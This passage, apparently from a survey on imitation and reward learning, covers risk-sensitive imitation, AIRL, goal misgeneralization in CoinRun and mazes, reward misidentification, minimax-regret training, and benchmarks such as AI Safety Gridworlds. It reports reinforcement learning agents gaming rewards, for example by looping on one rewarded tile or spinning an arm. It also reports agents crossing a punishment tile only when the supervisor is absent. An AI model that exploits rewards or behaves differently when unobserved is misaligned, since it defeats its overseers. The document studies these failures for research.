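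Santos and colleagues use the entropic risk measure, which Javed and colleagues also tried. They apply it to costs, so a higher value of its sensitivity parameter, β, gives more weight to bad results. Suppose the first risk fails 2% of the time and the agent otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. The average cost of copying is then about 0.02, lower than the 0.06 for staying safe. With β = 1, the entropic cost of copying is 0.04, so the agent still takes the risk. With β = 5, it is 0.34, and the agent stays safe.

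An agent that looks only at its current state can't follow a plan such as "take the risk twice, then stop". Santos and colleagues therefore expand the state to include a running record of the agent's visits. This creates far too many states to plan for in advance, so the agent simulates many possible futures before each move. Across 100 runs, raising β made the worst results less likely but usually made typical results worse.

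The experimenters repeated the test on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 squares of difficult terrain. On each of these squares, the agent has a 10% chance of getting stuck. Once stuck, it has a 1% chance of getting free at each step, so the average wait is about 100 steps, longer than the whole 99-step run. The demonstrator visited every square, and the experimenters exempted it from getting stuck. An ordinary agent that crossed all 20 difficult squares once would have about a 12% chance of never getting stuck.

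| β | Average distance | Median distance | Worst of 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.192 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

The most cautious agent almost never entered difficult terrain in the first 40 steps, but visited it more later. Santos and colleagues attribute the change to discounting, which makes getting stuck near the end matter less.

In both tests, the planner could simulate the environment, including the failures that the demonstrator had escaped. These simulations showed that the demonstrator had been lucky. A robot with only the recording would have no evidence that s3 exists.

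### Why matching the average can miss the tail

Even many typical recordings don't solve the problem if the robot copies only average behaviour. Suppose a driver wants her trip to take the same time every day. On half the days, a traffic jam delays her by 10 minutes. After a jam she takes a fast road, and on other days she takes a slow road that adds 10 minutes. Every trip therefore takes 10 minutes longer than the shortest possible one.

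A robot that doesn't remember the traffic can choose roads at random and still use each one as often as the driver does. Its average delay is also 10 minutes, but a quarter of its trips have no delay and another quarter have a delay of 20 minutes. Its worst 5% of trips have an average delay of 20 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the driver.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) matches average visits in this way. It trains a second program, the discriminator, to give each state and action a number f between 0 and 1, which is high if the behaviour looks like the robot's and low if it looks like the demonstrator's. The discriminator maximises

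E_robot[log f] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − f)].

The robot learns to lower the cost log f, which moves it towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two programs. If the robot's visits match the demonstrator's exactly, the discriminator's best output is f = 0.5 everywhere.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a small difference in visits can come with a much larger difference in the tail. If the visits differ by δ, the difference in CVaR can be at least δ/α, where α is the share of worst cases (so their 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 in BROIL). For example, suppose the demonstrator never crashes, a robot crashes in 1% of its runs, each crash has a cost of 100, and all other costs are zero. The robot's average cost is then 1 higher than the demonstrator's,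 but its average over the worst 5% of runs is 20 higher.

### RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *RAIL* by adding the CVaR of the robot's costs to GAIL's objective, so that the robot tries to reduce the cost of its worst runs as well as its average cost. They did this because they found that GAIL often produced more very costly runs than the expert on standard movement tasks. An earlier version, *RAIL* (2017), reports lower tail risk than GAIL without needing more data, and success with a simulated humanoid.

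Lacotte and colleagues object that RAIL compares the robot's risk with the demonstrator's average behaviour, so it ignores how much risk the demonstrator accepted. Their method, risk-sensitive GAIL, searches for the policy with the lowest average cost among those whose CVaR is no worse than the demonstrator's. Since the robot doesn't know the demonstrator's cost function, the method compares their policies under whichever cost function separates them most.

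They also question RAIL's experiments. They did not see the poor tail results that Santara and colleagues reported for GAIL, even though they used the same GAIL code. The test environments were deterministic, so the only randomness came from the robot's own choices. This makes them a weak test of caution about chance, and Lacotte and colleagues therefore added noise to four standard tasks:

- In CartPole, a push to the left has a 20% chance of being replaced by one between zero and eight times the normal force.
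- In Pendulum, the motor has a 20% chance of turning harder than intended.
- In Hopper and Walker, where simulated robots move on one or two legs, the noise affects the costs.

The clearest results are from CartPole. The table reverses the sign of the costs, so higher scores are better. The averages cover 10 random seeds and the last 100 policies from each training run.

| Method | Average score | Average over the worst 30% |
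|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 333 | 294 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | 319 | 208 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| Random policy | 12 | 2 |

RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL have almost the same average score, but risk-sensitive GAIL does much better in its worst runs, though still far worse than the demonstrator. In the other three tasks, the two methods' confidence intervals for performance in the worst runs overlap. Lacotte and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage when they average only the best 10 of the last 100 policies, chosen separately for each measure. That selection requires the true cost function, which a robot learning from demonstrations wouldn't have.

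The demonstrators in Hopper and Walker are another weakness. Lacotte and colleagues trained them on the original tasks without noise, so they could not learn to seek or avoid the risk it creates. Those two tasks can show whether a robot performs well in its worst runs, but they are a poor test of whether it copies a demonstrator's caution. The comparison is more meaningful in CartPole and Pendulum, where the demonstrator came from an algorithm designed to control CVaR.

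### Matching the whole distribution of returns

A single CVaR value describes only part of a person's attitude to risk. Two drivers can have the same average delay and the same worst 5% of trips but very different patterns of delay on their other trips. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) therefore try to match the demonstrator's entire distribution of returns.

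They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which results must shift to turn one distribution into the other. In the driving example, half of the robot's trips are off by 10 minutes, so the distance is 5 minutes. No robot that ignores the earlier traffic can do better. For instance, if it always takes the fast road, half of its trips are 10 minutes shorter than hers.

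Lazzati and Metelli solve this by letting the robot remember its total reward so far, rounded to a multiple of θ. They assume that the robot knows the demonstrator's reward function, and they propose two algorithms:

- RS-BC is behavioural cloning with this extra memory. It copies what the demonstrator did in the same state, at the same step and with the same total. In the driving example, it can learn to take the fast road only after a jam.
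- RS-KT also knows the transition probabilities. It records how often each total return occurs in the demonstrations, and then uses a linear program to find a policy that produces the closest distribution.

The algorithms were tested on 50 randomly generated tasks with two states, two actions and five steps, where the demonstrator could also use memory. The comparison methods were ordinary behavioural cloning and MIMIC-MD, an imitation method that is given the transition probabilities but has no memory. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's returns, with θ = 0.05.

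| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The methods without memory stopped improving with more data because they can't represent behaviour that depends on the past. When the demonstrator had no memory either, ordinary cloning did best, with a distance of 0.003 after 10,000 demonstrations. Rounding also affected RS-KT, whose distance with θ = 0.5 was 0.106, worse than ordinary cloning's.

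RS-KT should be most useful in large environments, because the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. In tasks with 300 states, RS-BC still had a distance of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT on these tasks because its linear program would have been slow. They measured only its error in estimating the demonstrator's returns, which was 0.008, and argue that the full method's error would be at most twice that.

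Luck is still a problem despite these results. If a disaster happens in 1% of runs, 20 demonstrations have an 82% chance of containing none. A robot that matches those 20 returns perfectly will then treat the disaster as something the demonstrator never risks. Even a good match can be wrong about rare cases, because a Wasserstein distance of ε allows the CVaR to differ by up to ε/α, which is 20ε for the worst 5% of cases.

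### Copying caution is different from doubting the goal

RAIL is designed to avoid runs with bad outcomes, while risk-sensitive GAIL and return-distribution matching are designed to reproduce a demonstrator's attitude to risk. BROIL and PG-BROIL address a different problem, misreading what the demonstrator wanted, and a method that handles one problem well can be useless for the other.

If the robot on the slippery grid knows the reward rule, there is only one candidate reward function, so BROIL's CVaR equals its average return and lambda has no effect. If a slippery cell gives −1 on average, BROIL treats it like an ordinary cell, even at its most cautious setting. A test on this grid would make BROIL look reckless, even though the test involves no uncertainty about the reward, which is the kind of risk BROIL handles.

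In Javed and colleagues' second Reacher task, by contrast, the demonstrations never enter the red region. The demonstrator's returns contain no information about that region, so matching their distribution can't show whether entering it would be harmful. Risk-sensitive GAIL allows for an unknown cost function, but only when comparing the robot with the demonstrator on the task she performed. RAIL's poor score on TrashBot is weak evidence about its ability to handle chance, because the robot there moved without random disturbances.

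RS-KT could even make a misread goal more harmful, because it matches the demonstrator's total returns under the reward function it is given, not her actions. If that function omits a penalty for lava, a path through lava and a path around it can have the same return, and RS-KT would not steer the robot toward the one she took.

A demonstrator's choices can also leave it unclear whether she dislikes a surface or dislikes risk. In the yard with the slippery surface, the short route saves 4 steps at a 10% risk of a fall. If a fall costs 30, a demonstrator who takes the long route must be averse to risk. But if a fall costs more than 40, she would take the long route even if she cared only about the average cost. Lacotte and colleagues point to earlier work that infers both a person's costs and her attitude to risk. To test both kinds of caution, an experimenter could put a slippery surface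 with a known cost and a dry surface with an unknown cost on the same map, and count the crossings of each.

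## Mazes with moved goals and walls: which goal was learned

Training data can leave even the basic goal of a task unclear. Suppose a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" lead to the same behaviour in every maze, so adding more mazes of this kind can't distinguish the two goals. An experimenter can move the cheese to find out which goal the mouse learned.

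Tests of this type make two features of a task coincide throughout training and then separate them. This deliberately creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later. Lavaland uses the same design, with two sensors whose readings differ only on lava. In the mazes, moving the cheese separates one possible goal from another, and moving a wall separates the goal from the route that used to lead to it.

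### A wall that moves between training and test

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a small maze in which a wall moves between training and testing. A robot modelled as a single point must reach a goal by passing the wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. A robot that repeats the demonstrated movements gets stuck, but one that has learned the demonstrator's goal can find the new route.

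IRL should do well here because the robot can plan with the inferred reward. However, that reward can have the old route built into it. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policy as r, where s′ is the next state. Over a whole path the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state. This is called reward shaping, and demonstrations in a single environment can't reveal whether an inferred reward contains it.

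Fu and colleagues show the harm with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the robot then returns to S. Without discounting, setting Φ to 0 for S, 1 for A and −1 for B moves the reward from the return journey to the choice in S:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in S | 0 | +1 |
| Action b in S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | +1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

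The best plan under both rewards is to keep choosing a. If the two actions are then swapped so that a leads to B, the shaped reward still gives +1 for a. A robot that follows it keeps visiting B and loses 1 in true reward each time.

A reward that depends only on the state can't favour an action for its own sake. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only, and IRL finds a state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy, the two differ only by a constant. The scale is no longer ambiguous because Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrator chooses with some randomness, so her action probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another.

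The proof also requires a condition on how the states connect that some ordinary grids don't meet. For example, if a grid is coloured like a chessboard and the robot must move on every step, it always alternates between black and white cells, so an extra reward for every white cell doesn't change its best policy. But if the robot can later stand still, the same extra reward gives it a reason to wait on a white cell. Allowing the robot to stay in place during training removes this ambiguity.

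### How adversarial IRL separates the reward from the route

The method in the paper, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a discriminator against the robot, as GAIL does. GAIL's discriminator ends up at 0.5 everywhere, which leaves no reward to plan with, so AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(F) / (exp(F) + π(a | s)).

D is the estimated probability that a move came from the demonstrator, π(a | s) is the robot's probability of making that move, and F is a learned score. Once the robot acts exactly like the demonstrator, D is 0.5, so F must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of making the move.

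Used directly as a reward, F would pay the robot for copying. Suppose she turned left at a fork 99% of the time. Going left then costs 0.01 and going right costs 4.6. If a new wall blocks the left side, one turn to the right costs more than 400 pushes against the wall, ignoring discounting. AIRL therefore splits the score into two parts:

F = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state and serves as the reward, while h can account for the shaping. In a deterministic environment with a state-only true reward, ideal training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant. The function h comes to represent how much future reward is available from each state in the training maze, so it is no longer correct when the wall moves. The robot then trains a new policy in the changed maze using only g.

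Fu and colleagues first checked this on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward, and the policy trained on it was optimal after they changed the transition probabilities. When g could also depend on the action, the resulting policy was only slightly better than random moves.

In the maze, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. The version that allowed actions in the reward encouraged the robot to follow its old path into the wall. The two versions differ only in whether the reward can depend on actions, which makes this the most informative comparison in the experiment. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method, also failed, but it performed poorly on most tasks even when the environment didn't change, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

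A second test changed the robot's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and it averaged 130.3 over five runs. A policy copied with GAIL scored −58.8 and did not move forward. An ant trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward helped but fell well short of the true one.

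These results depend on retraining the robot after the change. GAIL's policy was not retrained, because GAIL supplies no reward to train on. A delivery robot that meets a moved wall at full speed would have the same problem as GAIL's policy unless it could plan or retrain before acting.

Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance. In the unchanged Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward included actions and 892 when it didn't. A person's preferences may well include effort or gentleness, which depend on what the robot does as well as where it is. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) aims to learn transferable rewards that depend on both the robot's state and its actions. It uses a shaping term based on empowerment, which is roughly how much the robot's actions can influence what happens next.

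The goal stayed in the same place when the wall moved, so the maze can't show whether the robot learned to seek the goal or that location.

### Cheese that leaves the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the goal. They trained their agents by reinforcement learning, with the true reward throughout training and no demonstrations. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. An agent that gets lost or falls into a trap has instead lost its capability.

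| Task | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Runs to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Goes to the corner |
| Maze II | Yellow diagonal line | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Goes to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

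*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to a coin on the right. Only the coin gives a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, but the coin was at the end of every level, so agents could get the reward either by seeking the coin or by heading for the end.

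In Maze II, "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" fit the training equally well, so neither goal is wrong in itself. The agents' preference for colour came from the network and its training. Keys and Chests differs because its two goals, collecting keys and opening chests, never coincided completely. Only opening a chest gives a reward, but keys are scarce in training, so collecting every key is a good strategy there. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless and fetching them delays the reward.

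When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents ignored it much less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun test and reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Maze I needed more variation, as the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

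*CoinRun* (2023) reports correct generalisation with another approach, in which the agent keeps learning in the test levels without reward. This is an easier problem than the original, where the agent was scored on test levels it had never seen, but the approach could suit a robot that has time to explore before it acts.

### Working out which goal an agent has

An agent that misses the coin in CoinRun may have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end, since both goals fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall.

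The agent's reward estimates did not match this behaviour. Its network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent had passed through it. Across 950 images from the game, showing or removing the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The critic had therefore learned to value the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. Inspecting only the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of what the agent would do.

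Langosco and colleagues also tried to quantify the distinction between a wrong goal and lost capability. Their calculation takes a path through a 20 by 20 grid and estimates the probability that it came from an agent heading for some cell, with occasional random moves, rather than from a simple device reacting to the type of cell in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that went efficiently to the old goal after the goal had moved, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered randomly until it hit a familiar route.

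The first explanation is a form of IRL because it assigns a probability to each possible goal given the path. The experimenters scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained agents, and they supplied the full list of possible goals. They acknowledge that such a list is hard to define for large environments and that the calculation soon becomes impractical.

### Why a test of reinforcement learning matters for imitation

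Langosco and colleagues compare their result with the ambiguity of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If a person guided the mouse to cheese in the corner, her demonstrations would be as ambiguous as the reward was, because the goal could be either the cheese or the corner. The same test can therefore be used on methods that learn from demonstrations.

The two problems need different remedies, though. A Bayesian method can keep both "cheese" and "corner" as candidate goals and plan for both. If the mouse can reach both places and the corner is close to its path, a cautious plan would be to visit the corner on the way to the cheese. Training gave the agents in these experiments a single policy, with no list of candidate goals and no indication that the choice of goal was uncertain.

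The tests also show that a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the inferred reward is right. Many imitation methods finish by training a policy on the inferred reward, and if the cheese was always in the corner during that training, the policy can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new policy in the changed maze.

### Reward models that pick up the wrong feature

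In the mazes, the policy learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The reward can also be wrong when a program learns it from people's choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a neural network that learns to score robot movements from comparisons between pairs of runs. They use the term reward misidentification for cases where the learned reward predicts new comparisons accurately but a robot trained on it behaves badly.

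They generated runs by adding different amounts of random movement to an expert policy, and used the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, and they tested accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between separate runs. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The success rates are averages over three seeds.

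| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the robot can't explain these results, because in all three tasks the bad policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. On Reacher, for example, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4, so optimising the learned reward better would not have led the robot back to the target.

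The error arises in the feeding task because almost all the runs approached the mouth from the front, which let the network predict the comparisons from the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Suppose the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth. Moving it to the mouth reduces both to 0. Moving it on to 10 centimetres behind the mouth raises the distance to 10 but lowers the signed difference to −10. A reward that rises as the signed difference falls therefore keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head.

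In the Reacher training data, runs with fast joints happened to be slightly better on average. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin, which raised its joint speeds far beyond any in the comparisons, so the slight correlation produced a large reward. TrashBot's misleading white area involved a similar correlation, but from only three preferences. On Reacher, increasing the comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 4% to 10%.

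In these tasks, the robot caused the distribution shift itself, while the walls and goals stayed in place. It sought out the states with the highest predicted reward, and some of those states were unlike any in the comparisons. Measuring accuracy on new comparisons can't reveal this shift because those comparisons come from the same kinds of runs as the training data.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance called EPIC that depends on the chosen set of states. In the feeding task, a reward trained on error-prone comparisons was closer to the true reward on the training states than one trained on perfect comparisons (0.136 versus 0.165). On the states that robots visited during reinforcement learning, the order reversed (0.164 versus 0.130), so checking only the training data would have led an engineer to choose the worse reward.

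### What helped and what didn't

Removing features irrelevant to the task greatly improved results on Reacher, almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needed. The engineer must also know which features are irrelevant. This is easy on a small task because the experimenter wrote the true reward.

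Hiding a relevant feature, the food, from the network cut the robot's success rate from 97.3% to 4%. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs with the same limited view. With full information, the network reached only 60.3% in the main experiment, so the result for feeding depends on details of the set-up.

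Scratching remained difficult even with perfect comparisons, all the relevant measurements and no irrelevant ones. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right place, move far enough from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The network did not learn to combine its measurements to work out whether these conditions were met. Performance rose sharply only when the experimenters added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

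Two other remedies failed. Penalising the robot for leaving the states in the training data made its behaviour worse, because the robot could exploit the learned penalty too. Tien and colleagues also continued training for 50 rounds, each time adding comparisons with ten new runs from the current robot. These comparisons should have exposed the network's mistakes, but success stayed low. The researchers describe the test as preliminary, so it is weak evidence against asking people for feedback during training.

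The comparisons came from the true reward, with or without simulated errors, so these figures don't show how well a network would learn from real people, but they do show that the failure can happen without human error. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats this failure as the same kind of confusion that makes a CoinRun agent run to the right, except that it occurs during reward learning.

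### Letting an adversary choose the mazes

If a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere can correct the mouse's goal, training should include more of them. But they are hard to find when nobody knows which wrong goal the agent is learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses an adversary to find them, a program that looks for mazes where the agent does badly.

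They first prove that ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and finding it is worth at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other 99%, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this mouse.

The adversary instead looks for mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of up to 1 in a separating maze, however rare such mazes are. Training aims for minimax regret, meaning a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of this target, the policy's expected loss is at most ε for any later mix of mazes. The guarantee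 assumes that the agent can see the whole maze and that the adversary could have chosen every maze in the mix.

Regret is a better criterion here than low return for choosing training mazes. If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, so the mouse learns nothing from such mazes. An adversary looking for low returns could still fill the training set with them. An adversary looking for high regret ignores them because their regret is 0.

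This worst case also differs from the one in BROIL because the adversary considers many possible maps under one reward, rather than many possible rewards on one map.

### How many separating mazes training needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on a 13 by 13 grid: a new version of Maze I with the cheese in the top-left corner, a maze where the cheese lies on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of separating mazes in the training generator from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on 256 mazes from a generator that produced mostly separating ones.

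They compared ordinary training on random mazes with two adversaries:

- PLR⊥ keeps a store of mazes. It regularly samples new ones from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps those with the highest regret for training.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored mazes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

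Ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to be separating in the corner task and in Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in the dish task. Both adversaries succeeded with 1% in the corner task. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, worked well in all three tasks at every share of separating mazes above zero, including one in 100,000.

These thresholds depend on the task and on the experimenters' choices. In the dish task, for instance, they gave the agent six identical copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's, to make it more likely to learn the wrong goal. The 2% that largely corrected CoinRun would not have been enough for ordinary training in the corner task, so neither figure can be safely applied to a new environment.

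### Where the adversary still failed

An adversary can only select mazes that it can produce. PLR⊥ couldn't find separating mazes when the generator produced none. ACCEL also failed in the main experiments, because its changes never moved the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed changes that did, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the generator supplied no separating mazes. The method by He and Dragan for proposing new environments to a designer also depends on what its generator can produce.

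The adversary also has to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. The strongest results used a graph algorithm to solve each maze exactly, which is practical only because the mazes are small and fully known. The alternative was to use the agent's highest return so far in that maze. If a maze has ten keys and three chests and the mouse always opens only one chest, its estimated regret is 0, although its real regret is 2 without discounting. The adversary would then discard the maze, even though the mouse needs practice on mazes like it.

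This happened in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on random mazes. Its ability to alter mazes seems to have made the problem worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that better regret estimates are a priority for future work.

For imitation learning, their most demanding assumption is that the reward is reliable in the separating mazes. Lavaland breaks this assumption, since Alice's reward function is wrong where the terrain is new. If an adversary measured regret with her function, a robot that drove straight through lava would be assigned zero regret, while one that took a detour would appear to waste steps. The adversary would then select more mazes with lava, and training would teach the careful robot to drive through it.

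## Test suites with hidden scores and controlled changes

Researchers built most of the environments described so far to test one method or expose one failure, so they chose the hazards, maps and measure of success themselves. A test suite is a fixed collection of tasks that other people can use to test their own algorithms. This makes results easier to compare and leaves less room to shape a task around a new method.

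### A visible reward and a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents nine environments on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right and usually loses 1 point per step. Several grids have a goal worth 50 points. Each run, or episode, lasts at most 100 steps.

Each environment has two scoring rules. The agent trains on a visible reward. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want, and Leike and colleagues call it the performance function. Lavaland's true reward is similar, except that the robot gets evidence about it from the designer's proxy reward.

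In the absent supervisor task, for example, the short path to the goal crosses a punishment tile. Crossing the tile always subtracts 30 points from the hidden score, but it subtracts them from the visible reward only in the half of episodes where a supervisor is present. The short path takes 3 steps and the detour takes 9. Without the supervisor, the short path yields a visible reward of 47 and a hidden score of 17, while the detour yields 41 on both.

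Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem when its visible reward leaves out something the designers want. In their robustness problems, the visible reward and the hidden score are the same, and the difficulty is to keep earning the reward when conditions change or become hostile.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on every grid. On most of the specification problems, both algorithms earned a high visible reward but a low hidden score. They took the short path when the supervisor was away, and in a boat race they moved back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. These failures were expected, because neither algorithm had any way to learn what the hidden score measured. Leike and colleagues accept that the tests can seem unfair. They hope for general remedies, such as a preference for reversible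 actions or requests for human advice, and say that training an agent on the hidden score would not count as progress.

The suite has no task for reward learning because one proved harder to specify as a gridworld. The paper still suggests reward learning as a remedy for specification problems. For instance, a person could teach an agent that disabling an off switch is bad, then check whether it leaves the switch alone on a grid where it has received no feedback. Anyone who tests an imitation method on these grids has to supply the demonstrations, and so decide how much they reveal about the hidden score.

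### A bridge that moves by one cell

The lava world is the suite's test of distribution shift. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach its goal. It trains on one layout, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Unlike in Lavaland, the lava is present during training and the visible reward matches what the designers want, so the agent only has to cope with a changed map.

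One solution is to sense the lava at every step and steer around it. The other is to choose a route as far as possible from the lava on the training map. Suppose the bridge is three cells wide, and the start and goal are six columns apart, both level with the row just above the bridge. Crossing along the top edge takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, while the middle takes 10 steps and earns 40. If the bridge moves down by one cell, the top edge turns into lava. The middle stays safe whichever way the bridge moves, but an agent that maximises reward on the training map will choose the top edge because it earns 2 more points there.

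Sensing works however far the bridge moves, as long as the agent's information is up to date. Keeping a distance also protects an agent from changes between observations, but only within the margin it has left. On a bridge one cell wide, no fixed route would remain safe after the shift.

Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C's training sometimes collapsed. This makes the averages less noisy but overstates the performance of an algorithm that trains unreliably. On the changed map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5, while an agent that wanders for all 100 steps scores −100.

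Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others pushed against the same wall for an entire episode. The second behaviour looks more like lost capability than a badly chosen route. The agents received the whole grid as a table of numbers, including the lava's position, but they had never needed to use that position because it was the same in every training episode. Training on many layouts would probably have helped, but Leike and colleagues ruled this out because the test map would then have resembled the training maps too closely to require much generalisation.

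### MAGICAL: new scenes for the same task

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, brought the split between training and test scenes to imitation learning. They criticized the usual practice of testing an imitator in the same setting as its demonstrations, because this rewards exact copying.

In MAGICAL, a robot with a gripper drives around a flat workspace containing coloured blocks and coloured rectangular regions. Each of the eight tasks has one fixed starting scene for all its human demonstrations. The test scenes shift the objects slightly, rearrange them completely, or change their colours, their shapes or the physics. Two harder variants change several properties at once, including the number of blocks where the task allows it.

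In the FixColour task, every region holds one block, and exactly one block differs in colour from its region. The robot has to push that block out without disturbing the others. Recordings from a single scene fit both this goal and "push out whatever is in that spot" equally well. A person would guess the intended goal because the odd colour stands out. The trained robots instead drove a similar forward arc wherever they started.

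Toyer and colleagues gave each algorithm ten demonstrations per task and trained it with five random seeds. A perfect demonstrator scores 1 and a robot that does nothing scores 0. The table shows scores averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Demonstrated scene | Small shifts | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
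| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

These averages combine easy and hard tasks, so their standard deviations are large, between 0.16 and 0.42. The effect of a new layout is still clear, because scores fell close to zero on every task except the two simplest, driving into a region and pushing a block to a corner.

Common remedies helped only with small changes. Randomly shifting and rotating the training images raised cloning's score on slightly shifted scenes from 0.41 to 0.56, but hardly affected its score on new layouts. A camera view centred on the robot raised GAIL's score on new layouts from 0.03 to 0.22. Training on all the tasks together usually made no difference or lowered scores.

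A low score in MAGICAL could mean either that the robot misread the goal or that it couldn't carry it out. Some robots froze when a block had an unfamiliar colour, and either problem could explain this. The two were easier to tell apart in the moved-goal mazes because the agents still navigated well. MAGICAL also can't measure caution, since a robot that stops because it is unsure can score 0, just like one that pushes the wrong blocks around.

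### DERAIL: one skill at a time

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) makes failures easier to diagnose by using tasks so small that each tests a single property of an algorithm. The paper compares these tasks to unit tests, the short checks that programmers run on one part of a program.

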